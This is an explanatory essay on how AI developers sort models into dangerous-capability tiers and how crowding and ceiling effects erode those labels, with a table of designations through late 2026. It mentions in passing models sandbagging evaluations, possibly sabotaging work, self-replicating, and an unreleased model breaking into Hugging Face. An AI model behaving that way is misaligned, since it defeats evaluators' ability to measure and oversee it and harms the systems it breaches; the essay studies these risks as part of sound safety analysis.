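# Ceiling effects and lost resolution in AI capability tiers

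## How AI developers sort models into capability tiers

Companies that build the most advanced AI models test them for abilities that could help someone cause a catastrophe, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. Several of these companies then assign each model to a tier, which is a level of dangerous capability or of the safeguards the model needs. The ordered set of tiers for one kind of risk is a tier system, or ladder. The ladders are short. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has two named tiers, High and Critical. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, numbers its levels ASL-2, ASL-3 and so on, for "AI Safety Level". A short ladder is easy to act on, but if most new models end up in the same tier, developers can no longer use the tiers to distinguish them.

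OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family has three models: Sol, the flagship; Terra, a cheaper model; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. The family's safety report, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated 9 July, treats all three as High in cybersecurity and High in biological and chemical risk. This tells a reader roughly that each model may be able to give a certain kind of dangerous help, and that OpenAI does not think it has reached Critical. The label does not show whether Luna is nearly as capable as Sol or only just above the threshold for High. Luna may not be above the threshold at all, since OpenAI wrote that it was "treating" the models as High, not that it had "found" them to be.

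### From capability to label

A tier represents a model's underlying capability, such as how much it could contribute to a cyberattack if someone skilled got the best out of it. Nobody observes this capability directly, and it is probably not a single number, since a model can be good at finding flaws in software and poor at combining them into an attack. But ordered tiers only make sense if capability runs from less to more, so it helps to picture it as a line.

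On that line the developer marks capability thresholds. A capability threshold is the stated ability that moves a model into the next tier. Write θ for the underlying capability, h for the High threshold and c for the Critical one. The tier is then

- below High if θ < h
- High if h ≤ θ < c
- Critical if θ ≥ c

A model's tier is a step function of its capability, flat between thresholds and jumping at each one. Suppose the thresholds h and c are 40 and 80 on an invented scale. Even with perfect tests, models at 41 and 79 would share a tier despite being 38 points apart, while models at 39 and 41 would be in different tiers.

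Real tests are far from perfect, and people have to interpret the results to assign a tier. The best-documented recent case is GPT-6 Astra, the first model that OpenAI placed at Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) recounts that staff first ran the model on ExploitBench, a benchmark that measures how well a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%. The company worried that the answers might have been in the training data, a problem known as contamination, so it built a new set of 20 serious flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine inside the Chrome browser, that had been disclosed between June and August. Astra did much better on these than Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it produced working chains of exploits against both. OpenAI based its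 verdict on all of these results together and did not name a score that equals Critical.

OpenAI explained in April 2025 that an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. The group then advises the company's leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Leadership can reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

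Errors can enter at each step. Weak testing makes a model look less capable than it is. In an October 2024 entry in the public log of changes to its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's ability, such as prompting it to reason step by step. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. If that happens, OpenAI plans to find a way of testing that overcomes it, or else to assume a cautious upper bound on what the model could have scored. People also have to interpret the wording of the threshold. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 put one threshold at the point where AI would "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers noticed that this could mean doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve or doubling the productivity of researchers, which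 are different standards. Anthropic said in April that it had meant the rate at which capabilities improve.

### OpenAI's High and Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of risk and has separate capability tiers for each. The High tier is for capabilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, which the company defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Critical tier is for capabilities that could open an unprecedented new route to such harm.

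| Risk | High | Critical | What High requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with only basic training real help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, in making a known threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole engineering or synthesis of a threat without a human | Security controls; safeguards against misuse before outside release |
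| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without a human, or invents and executes new kinds of attack from a broad goal | The same, plus safeguards against a misaligned model when many staff use it internally |
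| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as a strong mid-career engineer assigned to every OpenAI researcher, against a 2024 baseline | Fully automates AI research, for instance by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Security controls |

Several of these thresholds contain an "or", so two models can reach the same tier by different routes. The baselines are also fixed in time. A 2026 model's biology tier depends on how it compares with the tools of 2021, so the threshold doesn't rise as models improve.

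OpenAI's framework at first contained little on the Critical tier beyond an instruction to halt further development until the company had specified adequate safeguards. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted this gap, which OpenAI had to fill for Astra. The company delayed parts of the model's development and release, and on 1 September 2026 it specified that the safeguards had to cover both malicious users and harmful actions the model might take without such a user. It released Astra two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). In practice, Critical has meant heavier safeguards and some delay, which is less than a reader of the 2025 text might have expected.

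Version 2, from 15 April 2025, is still in force, although OpenAI announced a revision on 18 August 2026. By then Astra had come close to Critical, and in July another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) and The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) both described this as a rewrite.

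OpenAI had not published a rewritten Preparedness Framework by the beginning of December, but it had published other documents to sit alongside the old one. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* gave early guidelines on the structured safety arguments that the company wants before large training runs, and said that it was still working on a framework to codify them. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sorted safeguards by stage of use: research, internal deployment and release to the public. Staff must review both the model and its safeguards before the model can move to the next stage, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). These stages do not replace the High and Critical tiers, because they describe where people are using a model, and the same model passes through all of them. The Frontier Governance Framework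 of May 2026 does not replace the tiers either. OpenAI wrote it to show how it complies with Californian and European law, and in it OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach.

### Anthropic's safety levels and Google DeepMind's alerts

In the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (September 2023), an AI Safety Level (ASL) could describe both a model and the precautions around it. Since version 2.0 (October 2024), ASLs have referred to sets of safeguards. When a model reaches a capability threshold, Anthropic must meet the ASL-3 Security Standard, which is meant to prevent theft of the model, the ASL-3 Deployment Standard, which is meant to prevent misuse, or both. People still speak of "an ASL-3 model", which strictly means a model that Anthropic runs under ASL-3 safeguards. The term doesn't indicate which capability threshold the model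 reached, if any.

The thresholds have changed more often than the names. In March 2025 Anthropic added one for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also split its AI research threshold into one for fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher and one for dramatically speeding up the growth of AI systems. Version 3.0, a complete rewrite from February 2026, introduced Risk Reports, in which the company estimates the risk from all its deployed models together, so that less depends on any one model's label. Version 3.3 took effect on 26 May 2026 and revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. It was the latest version on Anthropic's list in July 2026, and no later one is known to have replaced it.

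Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, uses what it calls critical capability levels. Each describes an ability, in areas such as cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, that would bring a heightened risk of severe harm if the company took no precautions. The system is distinctive for its "early warning evaluations", which staff run at intervals. Each has an alert threshold set low enough that a model should trigger it before reaching the critical level. A model can therefore be in one of three positions: no alert, an alert without the critical level, or the critical level. This gives more detail than a yes or no would, at least when the company publishes the alert. The third version of the company's Frontier Safety Framework dates from September 2025. Google had revised it about every eight months up to then, so a newer version may well apply by now.

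### Precautionary designation

Developers often make a precautionary designation, placing a model in a higher tier because they cannot rule out that it belongs there. Let p be the probability, given all the test results, that θ is at least h. An ordinary finding that a model is High requires p to be large, while a precautionary one only requires p to be too large to ignore, which for a cautious developer might mean 15%. Companies describe this cut-off in words without giving a number.

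Early in August OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in Astra. From 7 August it monitored all use of Astra with tools, and it required its strictest security for any work involving the model. It did not say that it believed Astra met the threshold until 1 September. For more than three weeks, OpenAI therefore applied much heavier controls only because Astra might have met the threshold.

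GPT-5.6's classification is less clear. In OpenAI's tests, Sol and Terra could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits but could not carry out complete attacks on hardened targets without help. This seems to rule out, or nearly rule out, one of the two routes to High in cybersecurity while leaving the other open. The phrase "treating as High" could describe either a finding or a precaution. A month later, OpenAI listed Sol among the models it had assessed at the High threshold, which sounds more definite. *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* (Coulton, 2025) reported in December 2025, well before these models existed, that the company was already planning on the assumption that new models could pose that level of risk.

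Anthropic took the precautionary route with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In February 2026, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that ruling this out was getting harder and relied on judgements "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, which was close to what it would have had to do if the model had crossed the threshold.

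There is a clear case for designating early, because missing safeguards could lead to deaths, while unneeded ones cost money and annoy legitimate users. But the tier then depends on the developer's evidence as well as the model's capability. Two equally capable models can end up in different tiers because one developer had better evidence, and a model can move down a tier after a good test even though the model hasn't changed.

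### Three uses of the same label

Much of the disagreement about whether tiers work comes from the fact that people use them for different things.

Developers designed the tiers to trigger safeguards. For this purpose, a tier only has to place a model on the correct side of a threshold. A model just past High and one close to Critical can share a label without harm if the same protections are enough for both. That is less obvious, and OpenAI does not always act as if it were true. It adapted the GPT-5.6 safeguards to each model, for example by adding new detectors of dangerous internal activity to Sol and Terra. Its monitoring rule announced in August covers training and tests with tools for models "of Sol capability or higher", which presumably excludes Terra and Luna, though all three are High. OpenAI defined this cutoff by naming a model because its tiers had no threshold at the right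 level.

People also use tiers to compare models. A customer choosing between Sol and Luna, or an official deciding which systems to examine first, wants to know which is more dangerous and by how much. They need to know how models differ within a tier as well as between tiers. Comparing models from different companies is even harder. OpenAI's High describes a capability and Anthropic's ASL-3 describes a set of safeguards, so nobody can rank an OpenAI model against an Anthropic one from the labels alone.

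Developers also use tiers to warn outsiders. When OpenAI said in August that Astra might be Critical, it explained that the public and the security community should know about a possible shift in capabilities. This use depends on the label changing when the danger does. Astra's label changed, and the press covered it within days. OpenAI called GPT-5.6 "a meaningful step up in cybersecurity capability", but the company had been treating models as High in that area since February, and the label stayed the same in July.

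## What a ceiling effect is, and how it differs from a crowded tier

OpenAI's cybersecurity label stayed at High from February to July 2026 while the models under it improved. This is crowding, where most models fall in one tier, whether or not it is the top one. "Ceiling effect" has a narrower meaning in psychometrics, the study of how to measure things like ability, mood and pain. It is a loss of distinctions because many people get the top score on a scale. OpenAI's label did not have a ceiling effect in July, because Critical was still above High. A scale can have both problems at once, but they need different fixes.

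### Ceiling effects on questionnaires

Psychometrics applies to tiers because assigning a tier is a kind of measurement. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes the first version of Anthropic's policy this way, treating its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) as an ordered scale for an unobservable risk. Doctors use the same kind of scale when they turn patients' answers about climbing stairs and shopping into a disability score.

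The Functional Independence Measure, which rates how much help a patient needs with everyday tasks, has total scores from 18 to 126. A patient who can only just manage every task alone scores 126, and so does one who runs marathons. If θ is a patient's real independence in the same units and T is the top score, the scale records the smaller of θ and T. A score of 126 therefore shows that a patient is at least that independent, but not how much more. *Establishing anchor-based minimal important change values for the functional independence measure*, a study of older people with spinal fractures in Japan, treats ceiling effects, and floor effects at the bottom of the scale, as signs of how well a scale distinguishes between patients.

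Ceilings also hide change. *Measurement properties of the Western Ontario Shoulder Instability Index in Dutch patients* points out that a patient who has the best possible score before treatment cannot improve on it afterwards. Scores slightly below the best are affected too, because every score contains some error. If the gap between a patient's score and the best possible score is smaller than the smallest change the questionnaire can reliably detect, a real improvement can't be distinguished from measurement error.

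By the usual rule of thumb, a scale has a ceiling effect if more than 15% of respondents get the top score. *Psychometric properties of self-report measures of eating disorder cognitions*, a systematic review, credits the rule to Terwee and colleagues. Some studies use other cutoffs. *Reliability and validity of the Arabic version of the Early Onset Scoliosis* questionnaire accepted anything below 30%, so a question about pain passed with 29.8% of answers at the top. *Assessment of the Psychometric Properties of the Tampa Scale of Kinesiophobia* used 20%, and counted any score in the top 5% of the scale's range as a top score.

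According to *The Childbirth Experience Questionnaire (CEQ)*, ceiling effects can often appear when researchers use an existing questionnaire with a new population. Capability tiers can have the same problem because the population of models being assessed changes with every release. OpenAI wrote its current thresholds in April 2025 and was still using them for the models of late 2026.

### Why the 15% rule fails on a short ladder

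The 15% rule assumes a scale with many possible scores. The Functional Independence Measure has 109 possible totals, so an even spread across them would put less than 1% of patients at the top, and 15% there would be a pile-up of about sixteen times that share. On a six-level scale, an even spread puts 16.7% at the top, which counts as a ceiling effect under the rule even though there is no pile-up. An even spread puts less than 15% at the top only if the scale has at least seven levels.

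*Cross-cultural adaptation of the Young Disability Questionnaire-Spine into Turkish* reports scores on long and short scales from the same group of children. On the physical and psychosocial scores, which run from 0 to 100, nobody reached the top and at most 1.5% were at the bottom. On a single five-option question about sleep, 23.1% were at the bottom and 14.6% at the top. The researchers reported a floor effect for the sleep question, although an even spread would have put 20% at each level. The number of levels must explain much of the difference between the scales, but it may not explain all of it, because sleep and physical disability are different things.

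On a ladder with only two tiers, one tier has to hold at least half the models. Both tiers are also ends of the scale, so under the rule the ladder always has a floor effect or a ceiling effect. OpenAI's ladder has three positions: below High, High and Critical. To pass the rule at both ends, it could have at most 15% of models below High and at most 15% at Critical, which would leave at least 70% crowded into High. An even split into thirds would fail.

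The percentage also means little with so few models. If a developer has six models on the market, one model in the top tier is 17% of them. With a lineup this small, it is better to measure how the models spread over all the tiers, using measures such as entropy or pair separation (the share of pairs of models that get different labels).

### Four ways to lose a distinction

When several models get the same result, an outsider often can't tell why. At least four reasons are possible, and each calls for a different fix.

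| Situation | What has gone wrong | What would restore the distinction |
|---|---|---|
| Saturated test | Models get full marks, or nearly, so the test can no longer rank them | A harder test |
| Top tier with nothing above it | Every model past the last threshold gets the same label, however far past it is | A new threshold above the last one |
| Crowded middle tier | Most models fall between the same two thresholds | A threshold inside the tier, or a published measure of capability beside the label |
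| Unspecified next tier | The tier has a name, but the developer has not settled what puts a model there or what follows if one arrives | Writing the missing definition |

Suppose four models have capabilities of 45, 55, 65 and 75 on the scale where High starts at 40 and Critical at 80, so all four are High. Adding a threshold at 60 would separate the two weaker models from the two stronger ones, while adding a tier that starts at 120 would change none of their labels. If each model then improves by 60 points, to 105, 115, 125 and 135, all four are Critical. The threshold at 60 no longer separates any of them, and the one at 120 now divides the weaker two from the stronger two. A harder test would not have changed any of their labels, though it might have helped the developer decide where to put the new threshold.

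A saturated test is a ceiling effect in the evidence, but the tiers can still work. When Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, OpenAI could no longer use that benchmark to measure the model's progress. It still had an empty tier to move Astra into, and it used newer software flaws and expert testing to get the evidence for the move.

But saturation can also cause crowding. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a good score on them does not establish that it has. OpenAI also designates models as past a threshold as a precaution, even without direct evidence that they are. If every new model does well on these tests, the tests can no longer show that any of them is below the threshold, and unless staff have better evidence, the whole generation moves up a tier together.

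The March 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* contained a shortcut of this kind. Staff could rule out both of the company's thresholds for automating AI research by showing that a model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Once a model can do those tasks, staff can no longer use the shortcut and have to test for the thresholds directly, which is harder.

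### OpenAI's Critical tier before and after Astra

In July 2026 all three GPT-5.6 models were at High on OpenAI's cybersecurity ladder, and OpenAI had not yet placed any model at Critical. The High tier was crowded, but there was no ceiling effect. The High label still meant that OpenAI did not believe any of these models had reached Critical, and the ladder could still register a large enough jump, as it did two months later. It could not show a difference between Luna and Sol, or an improvement that stopped short of Critical.

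A threshold within High would have fixed this. OpenAI's August monitoring rule more or less created one by setting its cutoff at Sol, but the company never made it a tier that outsiders could use.

Critical was also only partly specified at the time, since it had a capability threshold but no settled safeguards. The same ladder therefore had a crowded tier and an unfinished one above it. Finishing Critical made it usable but did not separate Luna from Sol.

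When Astra moved up, the ladder separated models better than before, because Astra and Sol now had different labels. The top tier hides no differences while it holds a single model, but it can once later models join. OpenAI introduced *GPT‑6 Cyber* in November as "a major leap in security research". The Preparedness Framework has no label above Critical to mark that leap, however large it was. The next model past the threshold will share Astra's label, and so will a far more capable one.

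A fixed top tier does no harm if its safeguards are enough for anything that might be placed in it. That may be true of BSL-4, the highest biosafety level for laboratories, which covers work with the most dangerous known viruses. It is a much bolder assumption for Critical, because OpenAI specified the safeguards when it had one particular model to protect against. Controls that are good enough for Astra could fail against a model that is better at evading them. OpenAI could add a tier above Critical when it revises the framework, and defining one would be easier now than when a model is already waiting for release.

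### ASL-4, the tier that never arrived

Anthropic's ladder had a different gap. In March 2025 all of its models were under ASL-2 safeguards, and its policy named ASL-3 and ASL-4 as higher levels. Anthropic had written capability thresholds that it expected to lead to ASL-4, including the ability to give substantial help to a state's weapons programme. It had also written, in one line, that ASL-4 security was meant to protect a model from theft by state-level attackers. For the rest of ASL-4, it planned to "add more information about what those entail in a future update".

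A model could therefore have crossed one of these thresholds, and staff could have known it, before anyone had worked out what ASL-4 would require. But Anthropic promised to describe the safeguards before it trained or deployed any model that reached the threshold. OpenAI did roughly the same with Astra.

Kasirzadeh had already criticised this part of Anthropic's first policy, which left ASL-4 and above to be defined later. The worry was that undefined levels make a safety standard a moving target and let a company postpone precautions indefinitely. Open-ended levels might also suggest that safeguards can always grow along with capabilities, which nobody has shown. One could add that a developer with no safeguards ready for the next tier has an incentive to read unclear evidence as falling short of it. Astra is some evidence against that suspicion, since OpenAI announced that it couldn't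 rule out Critical even though it had not yet specified Critical safeguards.

Kasirzadeh contrasted the open-ended ASLs with biosafety levels and wanted a discussion of whether AI levels should have firmer upper bounds. Firmer bounds would reduce vagueness, but a fixed top level makes a ceiling effect possible because dissimilar models can accumulate there. If a developer leaves the scale open-ended, the top level may have a name but no definition. Developers can avoid both problems by always defining one level beyond the most capable model, though this takes work each time.

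Anthropic has since stopped doing this with ASLs. The February version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps the term for the safeguards on existing models. For future capabilities, the company found lists of controls "overly rigid" and preferred to describe the kind of argument a developer should make about the risk. One of its new thresholds was for models that could significantly help expert-backed teams make novel chemical or biological weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. For such a model, Anthropic itself planned to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3's to a wider set of uses.

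Under that plan, a model could pass the next biological threshold and still carry the label ASL-3. ASL-3 had in effect become the highest level, because ASL-4 was unfinished. The information isn't lost altogether, because Anthropic committed to discussing in its Risk Reports whether it believes it has crossed each threshold, but readers can no longer get it from the ASL. To restore the distinction in the label, Anthropic would have to either define ASL-4 or name the threshold a model has crossed whenever it names the safeguards.

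### Whether capabilities come in levels

Anthropic left the next level open deliberately. It had committed to defining the evaluations for each level by the time it developed models at the level below, but it dropped this commitment in March 2025 because, it said, capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded to a new set of safeguards.

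The explanation seems largely right, though it also conveniently relieved the company of a demanding promise. The best evidence for it is the history of Anthropic's own policy, in which two abilities that shared a level turned out to need different precautions. In the first version, a model could reach ASL-3 either by creating a substantial risk of mass-casualty weapons or by showing a low-level ability to copy itself and survive without human help. A year later, Anthropic decided that the second ability, at that low level, did not call for ASL-3 safeguards, and turned the threshold into a checkpoint that only prompted further testing.

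By March 2025 the required safeguards also no longer matched across capabilities. A model that could help people with basic technical training make weapons needed ASL-3 protection against both misuse and theft. A model that could do the job of an entry-level AI researcher needed only the theft protection and a written argument that Anthropic had dealt with the risks of the model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic had set no threshold for cyberattacks because it did not yet know where one should go.

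A single ordered scale therefore misrepresents how dangerous models are relative to each other. Suppose one model has passed only the weapons threshold and another only the AI research threshold. They are dangerous in different ways, and neither is more dangerous in general. A single scale can only place one above the other or both at the same level, and all three placements are misleading.

A single scale also creates crowding. If there are three kinds of risk with three tiers each, and a model's overall level is the highest tier it reaches in any of them, there are 27 possible combinations of tiers. One has the lowest overall level, seven have the middle level, and 19 have the top level. Real models won't spread evenly over these combinations, since a model that is better at programming is often better at biology too. The more closely capabilities rise together, the more accurate a single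 scale is. But it will describe a model poorly if developers have trained it for one field or removed its dangerous knowledge of another.

OpenAI avoids most of this by keeping a separate set of tiers for each risk. The problem still occurs to a lesser extent within each set. In cybersecurity, for example, a model can reach High by two routes that call for different skills. To distinguish them, a developer needs to publish which route a model took, because adding more tiers to a single sequence won't separate them.

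Tiers can still be useful for triggering precautions. AIGI (2025), an AI governance group at Oxford, argued that tiers simplify risk management by supplying definite thresholds for stepping up precautions. A threshold can serve this purpose without marking a natural boundary, just as a speed limit can. Anthropic's point is an argument only against using the tier numbers to rank models.

### The EU rule on an unreached tier

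European regulators have a rule that bears directly on ceilings, in the safety and security chapter of the 2025 *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI). The experts who led the drafting described the Code, in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, as a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act, and said this chapter applies only to the most advanced models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the chapter goes far beyond current industry practice.

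Companies that sign the Code must define tiers for each systemic risk (roughly, a risk of large-scale harm) they identify. They may use other criteria only where tiers don't suit the risk and the risk is not on the Code's own list. The tiers must refer to capabilities, be measurable, and include "at least one systemic risk tier that has not been reached by the model".

In principle, this prevents a ceiling. A company has to make a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the European market. If the model has reached the highest tier, the company has to define a further one, so there is always a tier left for a more capable model. The wording refers only to "the model" under assessment, so a company with one model in its top tier could still assess a weaker model against the same tiers. It would have to add a tier only when it assessed the stronger model.

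OpenAI's European tiers show how it would work. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is also the public summary of OpenAI's arrangements under the Code, had three tiers for cyberattacks in May 2026. The highest, Tier 3, used the same wording as the Critical threshold, and three tiers were enough at the time. In September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, which meant it had also reached Tier 3. To offer Astra in Europe under the Code, the company would need a fourth tier. It may already have one that isn't public, since the Code gives the EU's AI Office access to the full framework while the public sees a summary.

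The Code's requirement for an unreached tier does not prevent crowding. In July 2026 OpenAI could have met it with every GPT-5.6 model at High, because Critical was still empty. A company could also define only two tiers and set the threshold between them so high that none of its models comes near it. All of its models would then be in the bottom tier, and the labels would not distinguish between them. This would satisfy the requirement, so if the AI Office objected, it would have to rely on other parts of the Code, which ask for "appropriate" tiers and a justification of how they keep risk acceptable.

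Other parts of the Code help a little more. Companies have to describe in general terms the safeguards each tier would require, which should prevent a tier that is only a name, like much of ASL-4. They also have to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their existing models has reached. If two companies' best models are both at High, but one company estimates three months and the other three years, the estimates would show a large difference between them. Companies don't have to estimate anything for their other models in the tier.

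## Which models have been placed in which tier since 2023

A rule that keeps one tier empty does little for resolution if developers put most of their models in the same tier below it, and for the most part they have. Developers announce where a model belongs in its system card or model card, the safety report that comes out with it. The table below gives the main designations by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with four kinds of verdict:

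- "Reached": the developer concluded that the model meets the threshold.
- "Not reached": the developer concluded that it doesn't.
- "Treated as": the developer applied the tier without clearly concluding either way.
- "Not ruled out": the developer applied the tier explicitly as a precaution.

| Date | Developer | Model | Risk | Tier | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sep 2023 | Anthropic | Claude models then available | Overall | ASL-2 | Treated as |
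| Mar 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3 Haiku, Sonnet and Opus | Overall | ASL-2 | ASL-3 not reached |
| Aug 2024 | OpenAI | GPT-4o | Biology; cyber | Low; Low | Reached |
| Dec 2024 | OpenAI | o1 | Weapons; cyber | Medium; Low | Reached |
| Feb 2025 | Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Overall | ASL-2 | ASL-3 not reached |
| Apr 2025 | OpenAI | o3, o4-mini | All three | Below High | High not reached |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | Weapons | ASL-3 | Not ruled out |
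| May 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4 | Overall | ASL-2 | ASL-3 not reached |
| Jun 2025 | Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Cyber | Alert | Critical level not reached |
| Jul 2025 | OpenAI | ChatGPT agent | Biology | High | Not ruled out |
| Aug 2025 | Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Weapons | Alert | Critical level not reached |
| Aug–Dec 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 | Biology | High | Treated as |
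| Aug–Dec 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 | Cyber | Below High | High not reached |
| Sep–Nov 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 | Weapons | ASL-3 | Treated as |
| Oct 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Overall | ASL-2 | ASL-3 not reached |
| Nov 2025 | Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Pro | Cyber | Alert | Critical level not reached |
| Feb 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.3-Codex | Cyber | High | Not ruled out |
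| Feb 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | Weapons | ASL-3 | Treated as |
| Mar–Apr 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.5 | Biology; cyber | High; High | Treated as |
| 9 Jul 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, Luna | Biology; cyber | High; High | Treated as |
| Jun–Nov 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | AI research | Below threshold | Not reached |
| Jun–Nov 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Biology | CB-1 | CB-1 reached, CB-2 not |
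| 3 Sep 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Cyber | Critical | Reached |
| 3 Sep 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Biology | High | Not ruled out |
| 22 Sep 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Sol, Luna | Biology; cyber | High; High | Treated as |
| 17 Nov 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra, Sol | Biology; cyber | High; Critical | Reached |
| 17 Nov 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | AI self-improvement | High | Reached |

"Biology" includes chemical risks, and "weapons" covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. The table has no rows for Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 or Gemini 4, so it covers late 2026 much more fully for OpenAI than for the other two companies.

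### The end of Low and Medium

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, had four levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. The company rated its reasoning model o1 Medium for weapons and Low for cybersecurity, so readers could tell that it was more concerned about weapons. OpenAI could release a model under this framework only if it scored Medium or lower with safeguards in place, which partly explains why models clustered in the lower two levels.

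In April 2025, the second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dropped the Low and Medium levels because, OpenAI said, they played no part in how it ran its safety work. That is a fair reason if tiers exist only to trigger safeguards, but outsiders can no longer tell whether a model would have been rated Low or Medium. OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini the day after the change and placed both below High in every category. Under the new version, o1's Low and Medium ratings would both have been reported as below High.

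### Opus 4 and Sonnet 4

Anthropic first placed its models in different tiers on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards and Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, at ASL-2. Every earlier Claude model had been at ASL-2. Anthropic had not concluded that Opus 4 crossed the ASL-3 threshold, but it could no longer rule out that the model would substantially help someone with basic technical training to make a weapon.

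The tiers worked as one would hope here, since a customer could tell from the labels alone that Anthropic was more worried about Opus than Sonnet. But the difference lasted only one generation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out under ASL-3 in September 2025, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 had the same label in February 2026. Of the models Anthropic released after the summer of 2025, only Haiku 4.5, the smallest, was still at ASL-2.

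Eight days before releasing Opus 4 under ASL-3, Anthropic also narrowed the tier's security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Until then, the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic called the revision minor, and it may well have been, but no model had yet been labeled ASL-3 under the stricter definition.

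### OpenAI's first High models

The first model OpenAI treated as High in biology was ChatGPT agent, a system released in July 2025 that could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, and applied the tier as a precaution. In June 2025, it had set out how it would strengthen safeguards and testing as its models approached the threshold, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

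GPT-5 got the same label in August. In December, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) described the safety measures for GPT-5.2 as largely the same as those for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. Every OpenAI flagship since has been rated High in biology, so the label did not change in the sixteen months up to GPT-6.2 in November 2026.

An unchanged label can rest on fairly tentative reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports four tests of practical laboratory knowledge, each with a score that served as a rough marker for the High tier. Astra passed the marker on three, but on one of these only because OpenAI counts refusals as correct to avoid underestimating a model that has learned to decline dangerous questions. OpenAI also suspected that two of the three had become too easy to be informative and was considering retiring them. It classified Astra as High as a precaution and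 added that further laboratory studies might change this.

OpenAI's wording became firmer in November, when it determined that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol "meet" the High threshold in biology. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card, noted that results on the tests for High were slightly worse than the previous model's. OpenAI may have had better evidence from elsewhere, but I would guess from the record alone that a change in drafting is the more likely explanation for the firmer wording.

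OpenAI's wording is inconsistent even within one document. The Astra card describes the model in one place as reaching High in biology and in another as "precautionarily" treated as High.

In cybersecurity, OpenAI's flagship models stayed below High until the end of 2025. The first model it treated as High was GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026. Here too, the company lacked definitive evidence of the capability but could not rule it out. It also treated GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5 as High that spring. By July, even Luna, the cheapest GPT-5.6 model, was High in both domains.

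OpenAI first used the High tier in both domains as a precaution. Doubt about a model's capabilities is enough to place it in a precautionary tier, and later models are hard to move out because they are usually at least as capable and the same doubt applies to them.

### How Critical spread

For about eleven weeks after its release on 3 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra was the only general-purpose model in OpenAI's main line at Critical in cybersecurity. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI added to the Astra card on 22 September, stayed at High. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Sol performed about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol, and that GPT-6 Luna did worse than GPT-6 Sol. The Safety Advisory Group judged this enough evidence to recommend placing both below Critical.

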